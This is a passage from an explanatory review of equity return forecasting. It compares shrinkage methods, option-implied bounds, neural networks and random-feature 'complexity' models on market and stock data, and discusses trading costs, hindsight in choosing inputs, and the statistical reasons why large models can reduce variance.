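The forecaster then regresses returns on z and estimates one slope instead of fifteen. Partial least squares is closely related to forecast averaging. If all predictors have the same variance, the average of the one-variable forecasts moves in exact proportion to z. Averaging fixes the size of those movements in advance, while partial least squares estimates it from past returns, which adds estimation variance.

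In 2013, Bryan Kelly and Seth Pruitt used partial least squares to forecast market returns from the book-to-market ratios of many groups of stocks. They reported an out-of-sample R² of 13% for annual returns and 0.9% for monthly ones. The choice of predictors may have mattered as much as the method. In *Deep Learning for Predicting Asset Returns*, Feng, He and Polson (2018) applied partial least squares to the usual economic variables from 1926 to 2016 and got a negative R² for one-month returns. Ridge regression, the lasso and the elastic net also had negative R² values.

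### Forecasts that learn little from past returns

The most drastic restraint is to stop estimating the regression slope. Campbell and Thompson instead used a formula for a company in steady state, whose expected return is its dividend yield plus its growth rate. The growth rate is the share of profits the company reinvests times the return it earns on that reinvestment. For example, a company with a 3% dividend yield that reinvests half its profits at a 6% return grows by 3% a year, so its expected return is 6%. If new investment earns exactly the return shareholders expect, the formula reduces to the current earnings yield, which becomes the forecast without any regression fitted to past returns.

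For the ten-year earnings yield, this raised the monthly R² from 0.32%, with an estimated slope, to 0.97%. Theory does not explain all of this gain, because the version with the weakest justification did best. Adding the growth term lowered the R² to 0.72%, and subtracting the average real interest rate, which is necessary to forecast an excess return, lowered it to 0.52%. In Campbell and Thompson's interpretation, false restrictions helped because they reduced variance more than they added bias.

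These gains also shrank. The 0.97% breaks down into 1.33% for 1927–1956, 0.51% for 1956–1980 and 0.01% for 1980–2005, although the growth-adjusted version kept 0.16% in the last period. Campbell and Thompson calculate that, compared with using the historical average, a moderately risk-averse investor from 1980 to 2005 would still have been better off with the fixed slope, by the equivalent of 0.46% a year, but worse off with the estimated slope, by 2.73% a year.

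Option prices offer a forecast that needs no history at all. Options on the S&P 500 reveal how much investors pay for protection against large moves, and from these prices one can compute a variance for the market's return, var\*. The link to the equity premium is an identity:

E[R] − R_f = var\*(R)/R_f − cov(mR, R)

R is one plus the market's return and R_f is one plus the safe rate. The stochastic discount factor m is the weight investors put on a dollar in each possible outcome, and it is high in bad times. For an investor who holds the market and has constant relative risk aversion γ, m is proportional to R to the power −γ. If γ is above one, mR falls as R rises, so their covariance is negative and the premium is at least var\*/R_f. The economist Ian Martin derived this bound in 2017 and argued that it is close to the premium. If options imply a volatility of 20% a year, the bound is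 about 4% a year; at 40%, it is about 16%.

Shiraya, Yamakami and Yamazaki (2026), in *Estimating the Stochastic Discount Factor from Option Prices*, estimate m instead of relying on Martin's bound. They model it as a flexible curve in the market's return, scaled by current option-implied volatility, and choose the curve that best reconciles past option prices with what the options later paid out. Past returns affect only a few coefficients, and the rest of the forecast comes from current option prices. For forecasts from December 2009, on data to February 2023, their R² against the historical average was 1.8% at 30 days, 7.5% at 90 days and 22.6% at 360 days. Their forecasts also generally beat the bound.

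The long-horizon figures are much less secure than they look:

- The historical average starts only in 1996. A one-year forecast made in 2009 therefore faced a mean of about 14 annual returns, and by 2023 about 27. By the arithmetic for trailing averages, anyone who knew the true constant mean would have scored roughly 4% to 7% against that benchmark.
- The test period holds only about thirteen separate one-year returns, although Shiraya and colleagues make a forecast every day. *Forking paths in financial economics* (2024), which uses equity premium prediction as a test case, adds that simple estimators are biased by construction towards finding long-horizon predictability.
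- Shiraya and colleagues settled on the curve's flexibility, a fourth-order polynomial, after comparing out-of-sample scores. At 360 days the second-order version scored 3.4%, the fifth-order version 10.4%, and the third-order version was so unstable that its R² fell below −500%.

At 30 days, by contrast, all five versions scored between 1.8% and 1.9%, and the short benchmark accounts for only about half a percentage point of that. The 30-day result is less statistically significant, but it does not depend on a choice made after seeing the results, and it comes entirely from the period when other predictors did poorly.

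### Neural networks on the same variables

Flexible models ought to suffer most from estimation error, but their record on the standard economic variables is mixed. Babiak and Baruník (2020), in *Deep Learning, Predictability, and Optimal Portfolio Returns*, gave twelve of Welch and Goyal's predictors to four neural networks. Three were ordinary networks with one to three layers, and the fourth was an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which carries information from month to month. All four beat the historical average, with R² between 1.6% and 7.1% when the investor adjusted the portfolio quarterly and between 16% and 23.8% when the adjustment was annual. Every linear regression did worse than the historical average. Zhou, Zhou and Long (2023), in *Forecasting the equity premium*, also report that deep networks significantly outperformed both regression and the historical average. In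 the study by Feng and colleagues, most deep networks had a slightly positive R² at one month, while all the linear methods had a negative one.

In *Forecasting the equity premium*, Xu and Liu (2024) tested the main methods of Gu and colleagues, four others and a combination, and found that these generally failed to beat the historical average. Larry Swedroe, summarising the study for the investment firm Alpha Architect, reports that random forests and another tree method explained more than 80% of the variation in monthly returns in the data used to fit them. A market-timing strategy based on the historical average had the best Sharpe ratio, 0.8. Xu and Liu attribute these results to the weak signal and the small dataset, since even ninety years of monthly returns are little over a thousand observations.

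| | Babiak and Baruník | Feng and colleagues | Xu and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1945–2018 | 1926–2016 | 1926–2020 |
| Predictors | 12 economic | 14 economic, plus squares and interactions | 12 economic, 12 based on price trends |
| Fitting window | Last 10 years | Last 50 years, or all data | Several schemes |
| Tuning | 100 random settings, retried at each portfolio change | Several fixed network designs | Fixed split, 85% fitting and 15% validation |
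| Networks against the average | Clear gain | Slight gain | Generally no gain |

Differences in scoring matter at least as much as differences in the models. Babiak and Baruník count forecast errors only in the months when the investor changes the portfolio. Their annual figures rest on about 64 monthly returns, one for each year, and they warn that their R² values are not directly comparable with those from studies that score every month. They also measure the networks against the mean of the last ten years. A forecast equal to the true constant mean would have scored an R² of about 0.8% against that benchmark, half of the LSTM's quarterly score. Campbell and Thompson's rule that a large R² implies unbelievably high profits applies here as well. A monthly R² of 7.1% should give the investor an annual Sharpe ratio above 1, but the network that scored it had a monthly ratio of 0.166, or about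 0.58 a year. That is still far above the 0.17 from using the historical average.

The fitting window is harder to interpret. Babiak and Baruník's three-layer network has more than a thousand weights and at most 120 months of data to learn them from. A short window works better when the relationship changes over time, but Feng and colleagues found that their networks did better with all past data than with a fixed 50-year window.

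Babiak and Baruník think much of the gain may come from restraining the forecasts. For their final forecast, they average the forecasts of five networks that start from different random values, and they argue that this lowers forecast volatility as combining regressions does. They also randomly switch off units during fitting, which works much like a ridge penalty.

As with combined regressions, the gains are largest in recessions. Babiak and Baruník measure them by the certainty-equivalent return, the safe return that an investor would accept in place of the risky strategy. With quarterly changes, this return was about 10.0% a year for the LSTM and 4.7% for the historical average. In expansions the figures were 8.0% and 4.9%, and in recessions 26.8% and 3.3%. The three ordinary networks did not beat the historical average significantly in expansions. An investor who expects few recessions,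 or short ones, can therefore expect much smaller gains than those in the full sample.

### Data to 2024

A test on more recent data suggests that the strength of the restraint matters more than its form. *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (2023), since revised to cover 1960–2024, uses 15 economic predictors and 20-year windows. Measured against the historical average, the lasso had a monthly R² of −0.46% and ridge regression −1.59%, with penalties chosen by cross-validation (repeated tests on held-out data). The study's own method, which adds thousands of columns of random noise to the 15 predictors and fits them all by least squares, had an R² of +0.37%.

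The noise columns contain no information about returns. They help because the regression spreads its fit across so many of them that the real predictors get very small coefficients, much as they would under a heavy ridge penalty. On the S&P 500 figures used earlier, a monthly R² of 0.37% would raise an investor's annual Sharpe ratio from 0.51 to about 0.55, before trading costs.

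## The case that machine learning forecasts individual stocks

The strongest evidence that machine learning can forecast returns comes from ranking individual stocks, which provide far more data than the market as a whole. Much of that evidence builds on the comparison by Gu and colleagues, whose design later researchers copied, restricted and challenged.

### Thirteen models on the same stocks

Gu and colleagues describe each stock in each month with 920 inputs. These are 94 characteristics, such as firm size, the product of each characteristic with each of eight economic variables, such as the Treasury bill rate, and 74 industry indicators (94 × 9 + 74 = 920). The products let the effect of firm size, for example, change with interest rates. Each month they replace every characteristic with the stock's rank, scaled from −1 to 1, so that one extreme accounting ratio cannot dominate the fit.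 To avoid look-ahead bias, they assume that monthly data reach investors up to a month late, quarterly data at least four months late and annual data at least six months late.

Gu and colleagues first fitted their models on 18 years of data and validated them on the next 12. They then refitted the models once a year through the 30 test years, because fitting is slow and most characteristics change only annually. Their three-layer network has 32, 16 and 8 units and, with 920 inputs, about 30,000 weights. To limit overfitting, they put a penalty on the weights, stopped fitting as soon as errors on the validation years started to rise, and averaged several networks, as Babiak and Baruník did.

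The table gives the monthly out-of-sample R² in percent, measured against a forecast of zero for every stock. The three characteristics in the second row are size, the book-to-market ratio and momentum (the stock's return over roughly the past year).

| Model | All stocks | Largest 1,000 | Smallest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on all 920 inputs | −3.46 | −11.28 | −1.30 |
| Regression on three characteristics | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
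| Elastic net | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Partial least squares | 0.27 | −0.14 | 0.42 |
| Curves for each input, no interactions | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Random forest | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Boosted trees | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Network, one layer | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Network, three layers | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Network, five layers | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.42 |

Unrestricted regression overfits badly, as it did for the market, and does far worse than forecasting zero. A regression on three well-known characteristics beats the elastic net, so adding inputs does not help by itself. The trees and networks do better than either. Gu and colleagues attribute the advantage of trees and networks to interactions between inputs, because a model that allows nonlinear effects but no interactions scores only 0.19%. In the three-layer network, for example, firm size interacts with short-term reversal,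 the tendency of last month's losers to recover and winners to slip. The reversal effect is strong and nearly linear among small stocks, but among large ones it appears mainly after a month of gains.

All the models rely on much the same inputs, chiefly recent price trends, followed by liquidity (how easily a stock trades) and volatility. As a check, Gu and colleagues added five made-up characteristics unrelated to returns, and these ranked among the least useful inputs.

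The differences between the better models are hard to distinguish from chance. To compare two models, Gu and colleagues average the gap between their squared errors across all stocks in each month, because stocks move together, and then test whether the monthly series differs from zero. A one-sided test at the 5% level normally requires a test statistic of 1.64, but adjusting for twelve comparisons raises this to 2.64. The five networks score between 1.73 and 2.07 against the elastic net and between 0.63 and 1.66 against partial least squares. Only one network exceeds 2.64, at 2.68, against any of the restrained linear models or the model without interactions.

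Gu and colleagues answer that false discoveries should occur at random, whereas the nonlinear models consistently do better. This consistency is only somewhat reassuring, because trees and networks fitted to the same inputs make similar forecasts and tend to succeed or fail together.

### What the rankings earned

An R² against zero also rises when a model captures the average gain on stocks. Long-short portfolios more directly test how well the model ranks stocks. At the end of each month, Gu and colleagues sorted all stocks into ten groups by forecast return, bought the top group and sold the bottom one short. A value-weighted portfolio holds each stock in proportion to its market value, while an equal-weighted portfolio puts the same amount of money into every stock and so leans heavily towards small firms.

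The four-layer network had the best value-weighted result. Its top group earned an average of 1.75% a month and its bottom group lost 0.52%. The difference, allowing for rounding, was 2.26% a month, with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.35. The regression on three characteristics earned 0.94% a month, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.61. When stocks were weighted equally, the network's Sharpe ratio was 2.45, but it fell to 1.69 when Gu and colleagues left out stocks below the 20th percentile of company size on the New York Stock Exchange.

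An R² of 0.4% can support returns of this size because it measures forecasts of individual stocks, whose returns are mostly noise, while a portfolio averages out much of that noise. The top group holds about 600 stocks in an average month. If their unexpected monthly returns were independent, each with a standard deviation of 15%, the standard deviation of their average would be only 0.6%. The actual portfolio was much more volatile, at 5.8% a month, because stocks in the group tend to share traits and move together, and because value weighting puts most of the money into a few of them.

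The Sharpe ratio of 1.35 comes from the best of the models, and nobody could have known in 1987 which one that would be. Gu and colleagues therefore also tested a rule that each year picks the model with the highest R² in the validation years. The rule picked the four-layer network only once in thirty years and still reached a value-weighted Sharpe ratio of 1.23, so choosing the model in hindsight explains little of the result. However, the value-weighted four-layer strategy lost 33% in its worst month.

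### Trading costs

All these returns are before trading costs, and the strategies trade a lot. Gu and colleagues measure turnover as the sum of the absolute changes in portfolio weights at each monthly rebalancing, excluding changes caused by price moves alone. The networks' portfolios turn over between 110% and 130% a month, compared with 23% for a portfolio sorted on firm size, which rarely changes quickly, and 173% for one sorted on last month's return. The networks' turnover is closer to the higher figure because they depend heavily on recent price trends.

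Those percentages probably understate the trading. The printed formula counts both the sale of an old stock and the purchase of its replacement, so replacing every stock on both sides of the portfolio would give 400%. A portfolio sorted on last month's return replaces nearly nine-tenths of its stocks every month, so it should show around 350%. The published figure of 173% makes sense if each replacement counts once. If so, the networks replace about 60% of each side every month, and an investor with a dollar on each side trades about $2.50 a month. A trading cost of 0.9% of the amount traded would wipe out the four-layer network's value-weighted return. Shares in large companies cost much less than that to trade, but shares in the smallest can cost more.

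Estimated trading costs exceeded the gains from a similar strategy. In *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals*, Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025) gave boosted trees only each stock's last 120 monthly returns, which led to turnover well over 100% a month. After they subtracted estimates of the gap between buying and selling prices, the value-weighted portfolio went from a gain of 0.98% a month to a loss of 0.40%, and the equal-weighted one from a gain of 1.81% to a loss of 1.48%. The same costs, about 1.4 points a month with value weights and 3.3 points with equal weights, would have reduced the return on Gu and colleagues' four-layer network to a little under 0.9% a month with value weights, and from 3.33% to almost nothing with equal weights.

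Applying one strategy's trading costs to another is crude. The cost estimates overstate the gap between buying and selling prices in recent decades by 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points, but they leave out the fee for borrowing shares to sell short and the effect of the investor's own orders on prices. The equal-weighted Sharpe ratio of 2.45, the figure most favorable to machine learning, is the least likely to hold up after costs.

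Strategies that trade less lose less of their return to trading costs. When Li and colleagues used accounting data and rebalanced once a year, turnover was only 14% a month. Costs reduced the portfolio's monthly return from roughly 0.95% to 0.73% with equal weights, and from roughly 0.40% to 0.25% with value weights.

Fieberg, Metko and colleagues object that machine learning's advantage over a traditional benchmark does not come from substantially higher turnover, but whether that holds depends on the benchmark. In Gu and colleagues' comparison, the elastic net has a turnover of 152%, higher than any network's, while the regression on three characteristics has a turnover of 58%.

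### Small and hard-to-trade stocks

An investor can lower costs by avoiding stocks that are expensive to trade, but much of the profit may lie in those stocks. Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2023) tested this in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* by removing them. They used US data from 1957 to 2017, refitted their models every year and tested them on the years from 1987. According to the summary in Advisor Perspectives' *The Promise of Machine Learning* (2023), the value-weighted long-short portfolios earned between 0.95% and 2.18% a month before any restriction. Of that, between 0.62% and 1.87% was alpha, the return not explained by exposure to the market, size, value, momentum, profitability and investment factors.

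finews.asia's *Is AI-Based Stock-Picking Overrated?* gives the size of the losses. The adjusted return fell by 62% without microcaps, the smallest listed companies, by 68% without firms that have no credit rating, and by 80% without financially distressed firms. From every 1% of adjusted return, an investor would have kept about 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 points. Avramov and colleagues also found that leaving out periods of high market volatility reduced profits considerably. These are the stocks and periods in which professional investors find it hardest to trade against a wrong price, which would explain why the mispricing lasts long enough for a model to find it.

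Long-short returns can be larger among small stocks even though Gu and colleagues' trees and networks have higher R² values on the 1,000 largest stocks than on the 1,000 smallest. Large stocks are less volatile, so the same skill yields a higher R². They also follow the market more closely, and forecasting the market's general level well raises an R² measured against a forecast of zero but adds nothing to a long-short portfolio's return. That return depends on the gap between good and bad stocks, which is wider among small firms. Li and colleagues, using accounting data, found a value-weighted long-short return of 1.16% a month among stocks below the median size, compared with 0.27%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, among those above it.

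Advisor Perspectives notes that the restrictions reduced the returns of ordinary regressions and portfolios sorted on single anomalies by a similar proportion. Machine learning therefore kept its lead, but with smaller returns. *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* reports that, even under the restrictions, the deep learning signals remained profitable in long positions and in recent years, with low downside risk. The profits from long positions matter for pension funds and other investors who cannot sell short. finews.asia reports that the long-short return was 3.56% a month during the 2008 financial crisis, even without microcaps.

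### Longer horizons and the years since 2000

An investor could avoid frequent trading by forecasting a year ahead and trading once a year. Gu and colleagues' three-layer network has an R² of 3.4% for annual returns, and they conclude that the models capture differences in expected return that persist over business cycles. But R² rises with the horizon even when a forecast gets no better. If a stock's expected return stayed constant for a year and the monthly surprises were independent, the annual R² would be about twelve times the monthly one, or 4.8% for this network. The actual figure is lower, which suggests that part of the signal fades within months.

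Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2023) compared forecast horizons directly in *Predicting Returns with Machine Learning across Horizons, Firm Size, and Time*. They fitted eight models to 153 characteristics of US stocks from 1972 to 2020. They used seven years of data to fit each model and three to validate it, forecast the next year, and then moved the whole window forward. Their value-weighted portfolios bought the fifth of stocks with the highest forecasts and shorted the fifth with the lowest.

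According to CXO Advisory's *Robustness of Machine Learning Return Forecasting*, monthly forecasts earned annual alphas of 10.2% to 19.2% before costs, depending on the model, and annual forecasts earned 4.1% to 9.8%. For large stocks in 2001–2020, the annual forecasts of all eight models had negative alphas, between −3.7% and −0.4%. Cakici and colleagues conclude that machine learning works for short horizons, small firms and early data and disappoints elsewhere, but a large investor today mostly faces the conditions where it disappoints.

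Their design probably makes the models look somewhat weaker than they are. Seven years is short for learning interactions among 153 inputs, and Gu and colleagues began with 18 years and added one at each refit. In Li and colleagues' tests with accounting data, boosted trees earned 0.83% a month when fitted to a moving 24-year window and 0.95% when fitted to all past data. The shorter window may explain part of the weak results for large stocks, but probably not all of them, because every model falls short.

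Other studies also show weaker results in recent years. In Gu and colleagues' value-weighted portfolios, selling the worst-ranked stocks short earned almost nothing after 2000, even before the fees for borrowing them. Goulet Coulombe and Göbel (2022), in *Maximally Machine-Learnable Portfolios*, describe fading predictability in the 15 years to 2019 as a common finding. Their own method, which searches for the mix of large stocks whose combined return is easiest to forecast from standard economic variables, did better in those years. Its R² was above 4%, helped by the financial crisis, but it had struggled to exceed zero from the late 1980s to the mid-2000s.

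As with the market predictors, one explanation for the fading is that investors trade on published research. Li and colleagues' accounting data allow a partial check, since most of their inputs never appeared in a journal as anomalies. They found no significant difference between returns in 1987–2003 and in 2003–2019, as one would expect if publication causes the decline. But the check is weak because, at the published volatility of 3.26% a month, even a halving of the equal-weighted return between the two periods, from about 1.27% to 0.63%, would have been only borderline significant.

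### Inputs chosen with hindsight

The 94 characteristics come from decades of published research, and researchers discovered many of them during the test years. No split of the data can solve this problem. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time Machine Learning in the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, give the example of asset growth. Firms whose total assets grow quickly tend to have low returns afterwards, but the paper that established this appeared in 2008. An investor in 1987 would have had no reason to pick this measure from thousands of other accounting measures. A model that uses asset growth as an input for 1987 has look-ahead bias, even if it estimates every coefficient from earlier data.

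To remove the hindsight, Li and colleagues built inputs mechanically. They took 240 items from company accounts and applied 76 transformations to each, such as changes and ratios, which left 18,113 usable signals. They fitted boosted trees and neural networks to forecast each stock's return over the next year, with 12 years for fitting, 12 for validation and 1987–2019 for testing. The most important signals for the trees included some that few economists would have listed, such as those built from excise taxes and minority interests (outside shareholders' stakes in subsidiaries).

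They then ran the same methods on two published lists of anomalies to check that any weakness came from the inputs rather than their code. One list has the 94 characteristics that Gu and colleagues used, and the other has 207. The table gives annual Sharpe ratios before costs from the 2025 version of the study.

| Inputs | Boosted trees, equal-weighted | Boosted trees, value-weighted | One-layer network, equal-weighted | One-layer network, value-weighted |
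|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18,113 unselected accounting signals | 1.02 | 0.30 | 1.16 | 0.70 |
| Last 120 monthly returns | 1.77 | 0.66 | 1.77 | 0.79 |
| 94 published characteristics | 2.35 | 0.72 | 2.62 | 0.88 |
| 207 published characteristics | 3.64 | 1.25 | 3.46 | 1.40 |

With published inputs, Li and colleagues reproduce the strength of Gu and colleagues' results, and they exceed it with boosted trees and equal weights. The replication is useful because it used different software and three more years of data. The same methods earn less than half as much with unselected accounting signals, a gap Li and colleagues attribute to knowing which inputs would turn out to matter.

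Part of the gap has other causes. The unselected signals contain no prices, while the most important inputs in Gu and colleagues' models are price trends, liquidity and volatility. To address this, the 2023 draft removes last month's return from the list of 94, which lowered the trees' equal-weighted return only from 3.57% to 3.04% a month. But momentum, volatility and firm size stayed on the list. The accounting strategy also forecasts annual returns and trades once a year, and Cakici and colleagues' alphas for annual forecasts were roughly half those for monthly ones. The gap is also narrower in value-weighted portfolios, which matter most to large investors. For the one-layer network, moving from 18,113 unselected signals to 94 published ones raises the value-weighted Sharpe ratio only from 0.70 to 0.88, although it more than doubles the return.

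Hindsight would be a smaller problem if an investor could have found good inputs at the time. In the published version, at a referee's suggestion, Li and colleagues tested a simple rule for finding them. Each year, the rule builds a long-short portfolio from each of the 18,113 signals, computes how reliably each portfolio has earned an alpha so far, then buys the best tenth and shorts the worst tenth. The strategy's Sharpe ratio was 1.60 with equal weights and 1.17 with value weights, well above those of the trees and networks on the same data. It earned only 0.80% a month with value weights, but very steadily, because it spreads its money over some 3,600 portfolios.

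The ranking result changed Li and colleagues' argument. In 2023 they concluded that investors could not have carried out strategies using published anomalies at the time, and that the gains from machine learning were modest. In 2025, although the returns for the tree models were the same, they argue that real-time investors who chose their inputs well could have made large gains. They cite an estimate that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print lucky findings, accounts for only about 12% of published anomalies' returns. If that is right, most of the anomalies are real, and the advantage of hindsight is knowing where to look for them.

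Even the ranking rule involves some hindsight, because two economists published the approach in 2017, after most of the test period. Li and colleagues concede that investors in the 1980s and 1990s may also have lacked the computers and algorithms for the machine learning strategies. But they accept that published inputs are appropriate for measuring how expected returns differ between stocks, which was Gu and colleagues' stated purpose. The objection applies to treating the Sharpe ratio of 1.35 as performance an investor could have achieved. Bryan Kelly, one of Gu's co-authors, has also urged realistic expectations. *Can Machines "Learn" Finance?* (Israel, Kelly and Moskowitz, 2020) argues that the success of machine learning in asset management depends on economic theory and human expertise.

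*Machine Learning, Thematic Feature Grouping, and the Magnificent Seven* (2026) supports the point about choosing inputs, but its positive results are fragile. It covers only Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Tesla and Nvidia, with monthly data from 2010 to 2023 and tests from 2015. A regression on all 154 characteristics had an R² of about −70%, while models restricted to one theme at a time did better. The best theme, short-term reversal, reached 0.76%, and seasonal patterns reached 0.61%. These are the highest scores among 13 themes and several models, and they are measured against the historical average, which Gu and colleagues found to be a weak benchmark for single stocks. The study also reports that firm size predicts better in recessions, but the test years contain only one US recession, which lasted two months.

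## The case that very large models forecast the market too

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argue that a market forecaster should use far more parameters than there are months of data, as long as the coefficients stay small. Rules that restrain a forecast, such as averaging many regressions or penalising coefficients, seem to imply the opposite, that the model should be small, because they limit how much it can learn from a few hundred noisy returns. The study appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024 and uses the same predictors that Welch and Goyal had found to forecast poorly. In slides for a talk, *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou summarise their advice on the number of parameters, P, as "Use the largest P you can compute."

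### From 15 predictors to 12,000 features

The raw data are 15 monthly series from 1926 to 2020. Fourteen are standard predictors such as the dividend-price ratio, the Treasury bill rate and inflation, and the fifteenth is the previous month's market return. The method has five steps.

1. **Scaling.** Kelly and colleagues divide each predictor by its standard deviation to date, and each market return by its standard deviation over the previous 12 months, so that calm and turbulent periods count about equally. This uses up the first three years of data.
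2. **Random features.** They draw 15 random weights from a normal distribution, multiply each predictor by its weight, add up the results and double the total. The sine and cosine of that number are two random Fourier features. Repeating the draw 6,000 times gives 12,000 features.
3. **Regression.** They fit a ridge regression of the next month's return on these features, using only the last T months, where T is 12, 60 or 120.
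4. **Trading.** The position in the market equals the forecast. A forecast of 0.2 means holding 0.2 units of the scaled market, and a forecast of −0.1 means selling 0.1 units short. The strategy's return is the forecast times the actual return.
5. **Repetition.** They move the window forward a month and start again from step 3, up to 2020. They then repeat the whole exercise 1,000 times with new random weights and average the performance figures.

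The penalty in step 3 ranges from 0.001, which is almost no penalty, to 1,000. The regression has no constant term, so a heavy penalty pulls the forecast towards zero rather than the historical average.

The forecast is linear in the features but can be almost any smooth function of the 15 predictors. The model is equivalent to a neural network with one hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and fixed and only the second set is fitted. Kelly and colleagues can therefore raise the number of features from 2 to 12,000 without adding new information. With 12 months of data, the largest model has 1,000 coefficients for every observation.

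### What the strategies earned

A market-timing strategy can make money just by holding stocks most of the time, because stocks have risen on average. Kelly and colleagues therefore measure each strategy's alpha against the market alone. The information ratio is this alpha divided by the volatility of the returns that the market does not explain. The table compares their largest model with an ordinary regression on the 15 predictors. "Heavy" means a penalty of 1,000. The t-statistics in brackets test whether the alpha differs from zero.

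| Window | Model | Penalty | Monthly R², % | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 15 predictors | Almost none | −9,764 | −0.11 | −0.16 (−1.6) |
| 12 months | 15 predictors | Heavy | −3.8 | 0.46 | 0.33 (3.1) |
| 12 months | 12,000 features | Heavy | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.31 (2.9) |
| 60 months | 15 predictors | Almost none | −96.6 | 0.00 | −0.07 (−0.6) |
| 60 months | 15 predictors | Heavy | −0.5 | 0.44 | 0.10 (0.9) |
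| 60 months | 12,000 features | Heavy | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.25 (2.3) |
| 120 months | 15 predictors | Almost none | −26.6 | 0.20 | 0.14 (1.2) |
| 120 months | 15 predictors | Heavy | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.13 (1.2) |
| 120 months | 12,000 features | Heavy | 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.24 (2.2) |

The large model has a significant alpha with all three windows, while the penalised regression on 15 predictors has one only with the 12-month window. Even with that window, the large model has an information ratio of 0.26 (t = 2.5) relative to the regression, and its worst monthly loss is 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 2.4 for the regression.

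Performance also changes with model size much as the theory predicts. With 12 months of data and almost no penalty, the average return rises almost linearly until there are as many features as months, then levels off. The Sharpe ratio dips near that point because volatility spikes. With heavier penalties, the average return rises more slowly but keeps rising up to the largest models. For the largest models, the Sharpe ratio generally exceeds 0.4, and the t-statistic of the alpha is between 2.6 and 2.9 whichever penalty is used.

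The gain is smaller than some descriptions suggest. In their introduction, Kelly and colleagues present 0.47 as the improvement over buying and holding, but in their results it is the strategy's own Sharpe ratio. The best fixed mix of the market and the strategy has a squared Sharpe ratio equal to the market's squared ratio plus the square of the strategy's information ratio, which is 0.31. Guo and Wachter's figures put the market's ratio at about 0.42 a year, so adding the strategy would raise it to about 0.52. The slides show the ratio nearly doubling, which cannot be right. The strategy is itself one of the possible mixes, so the market's ratio must have been at least √(0.47² − 0.31²), or 0.35, which is too high for the strategy to nearly double it.

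Kelly and colleagues define R² against a forecast of zero. By the earlier arithmetic, a forecaster who knew only the market's true average return would have an R² of about 1.5%, more than any model in the table, so the evidence that the models can time the market is their alpha.

The strategy rarely shorts the market, and its short positions are small. Kelly and colleagues interpret this as the model learning from the data to follow Campbell and Thompson's rule against negative forecasts. Explicitly imposing the rule raises the 12-month Sharpe ratio from 0.47 to 0.54, so the remaining short positions hurt performance.

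They also report that the strategy cut its position before 14 of the 15 recessions in the sample, all but the one in 1945. But only 14 US recessions began between 1930 and 2020, so the count must include the one that began in August 1929, before the forecasts began. The position is close to zero for most values of the predictors, so a low position before a recession is less surprising.

The strategy's average return from 1975 to 2020 was about half that of 1930 to 1974, with similar volatility, so its information ratio also roughly halved. If the ratio fell from about 0.4 to 0.2, the t-statistic for the later 46 years would be about 1.4, which is not significant. From about 1968, the model gave fewer buy signals and the positions were smaller.

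A model trained on a 12-month window might only be following the recent trend. Predictors such as the dividend-price ratio barely move within a year, so a regression on them gives every past return nearly the same weight, which amounts to momentum. The penalised regression on 15 predictors had a 92% correlation with a 12-month momentum strategy, but the large model's correlation was only 42%. With both strategies scaled to 20% volatility, the large model earned 5.8% a year beyond what momentum explained (t = 3.0). Critics dispute this reading of the 12-month results, and Malamud and Kelly (2025) reply in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* that the challenges have little bearing on the original findings.

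In *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) extend the analysis to foreign shares, bonds, commodities, currencies and interest rates, and find that larger models perform better there too.

### Why more parameters can mean less variance

Least squares becomes unreliable as the number of coefficients approaches the number of observations. With 12 coefficients and 12 months, exactly one set of coefficients fits every month perfectly. Most of what it fits is noise, and fitting noise exactly can require enormous coefficients. The regression on 15 predictors and 12 months is close to this point. When it was fitted with almost no penalty, trading on its forecasts once lost 98 standard deviations in a single month.

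When a model has more coefficients than months of data, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. Ridgeless regression, the limit of ridge regression as the penalty goes to zero, picks the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The more features there are, the smaller that sum can be.

Suppose we have one month of data, in which the return was 3% and every feature equalled 1. A model with one feature must have a coefficient of 3. With nine features, any coefficients that add up to 3 fit perfectly, and the set with the smallest sum of squares is ⅓ each. Now suppose each feature is +1 or −1 at random in a new month. The one-feature model forecasts either +3% or −3%. The nine-feature model's forecast has a standard deviation of 1%, and with 900 features this falls to 0.1%. All three models fit the first month perfectly, but the largest usually forecasts a return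 close to zero in a month that does not resemble it.

Adding features therefore shrinks the forecasts, much as a ridge penalty does, and the variance falls. Statisticians call this pattern double descent because the forecast error falls, rises to a peak when the number of coefficients equals the number of observations, and then falls again.

Shrinkage alone would not favour a large model over a small one with a heavy penalty. The argument also relies on the true relationship between predictors and returns being unknown and probably curved, so that a small model misses much of it. Kelly and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with the best penalty, the expected R² and expected Sharpe ratio both rise with every added feature, unless the smaller model happens to be the correct one. They rise because approximating the true relationship more closely improves forecasts by more than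 the error from estimating extra coefficients worsens them.

Their own numerical illustration shows the size of the effect. The truth has ten coefficients per observation, and someone who knew them all would have an R² of 16.7%. Their formulas give the following for a forecaster who has to estimate them:

- A model with one coefficient per observation has an R² of 0.03% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.016 per period.
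- A model with all ten has an R² of 0.27% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.052.

The large model is much better, yet it recovers less than 2% of the predictability that exists.

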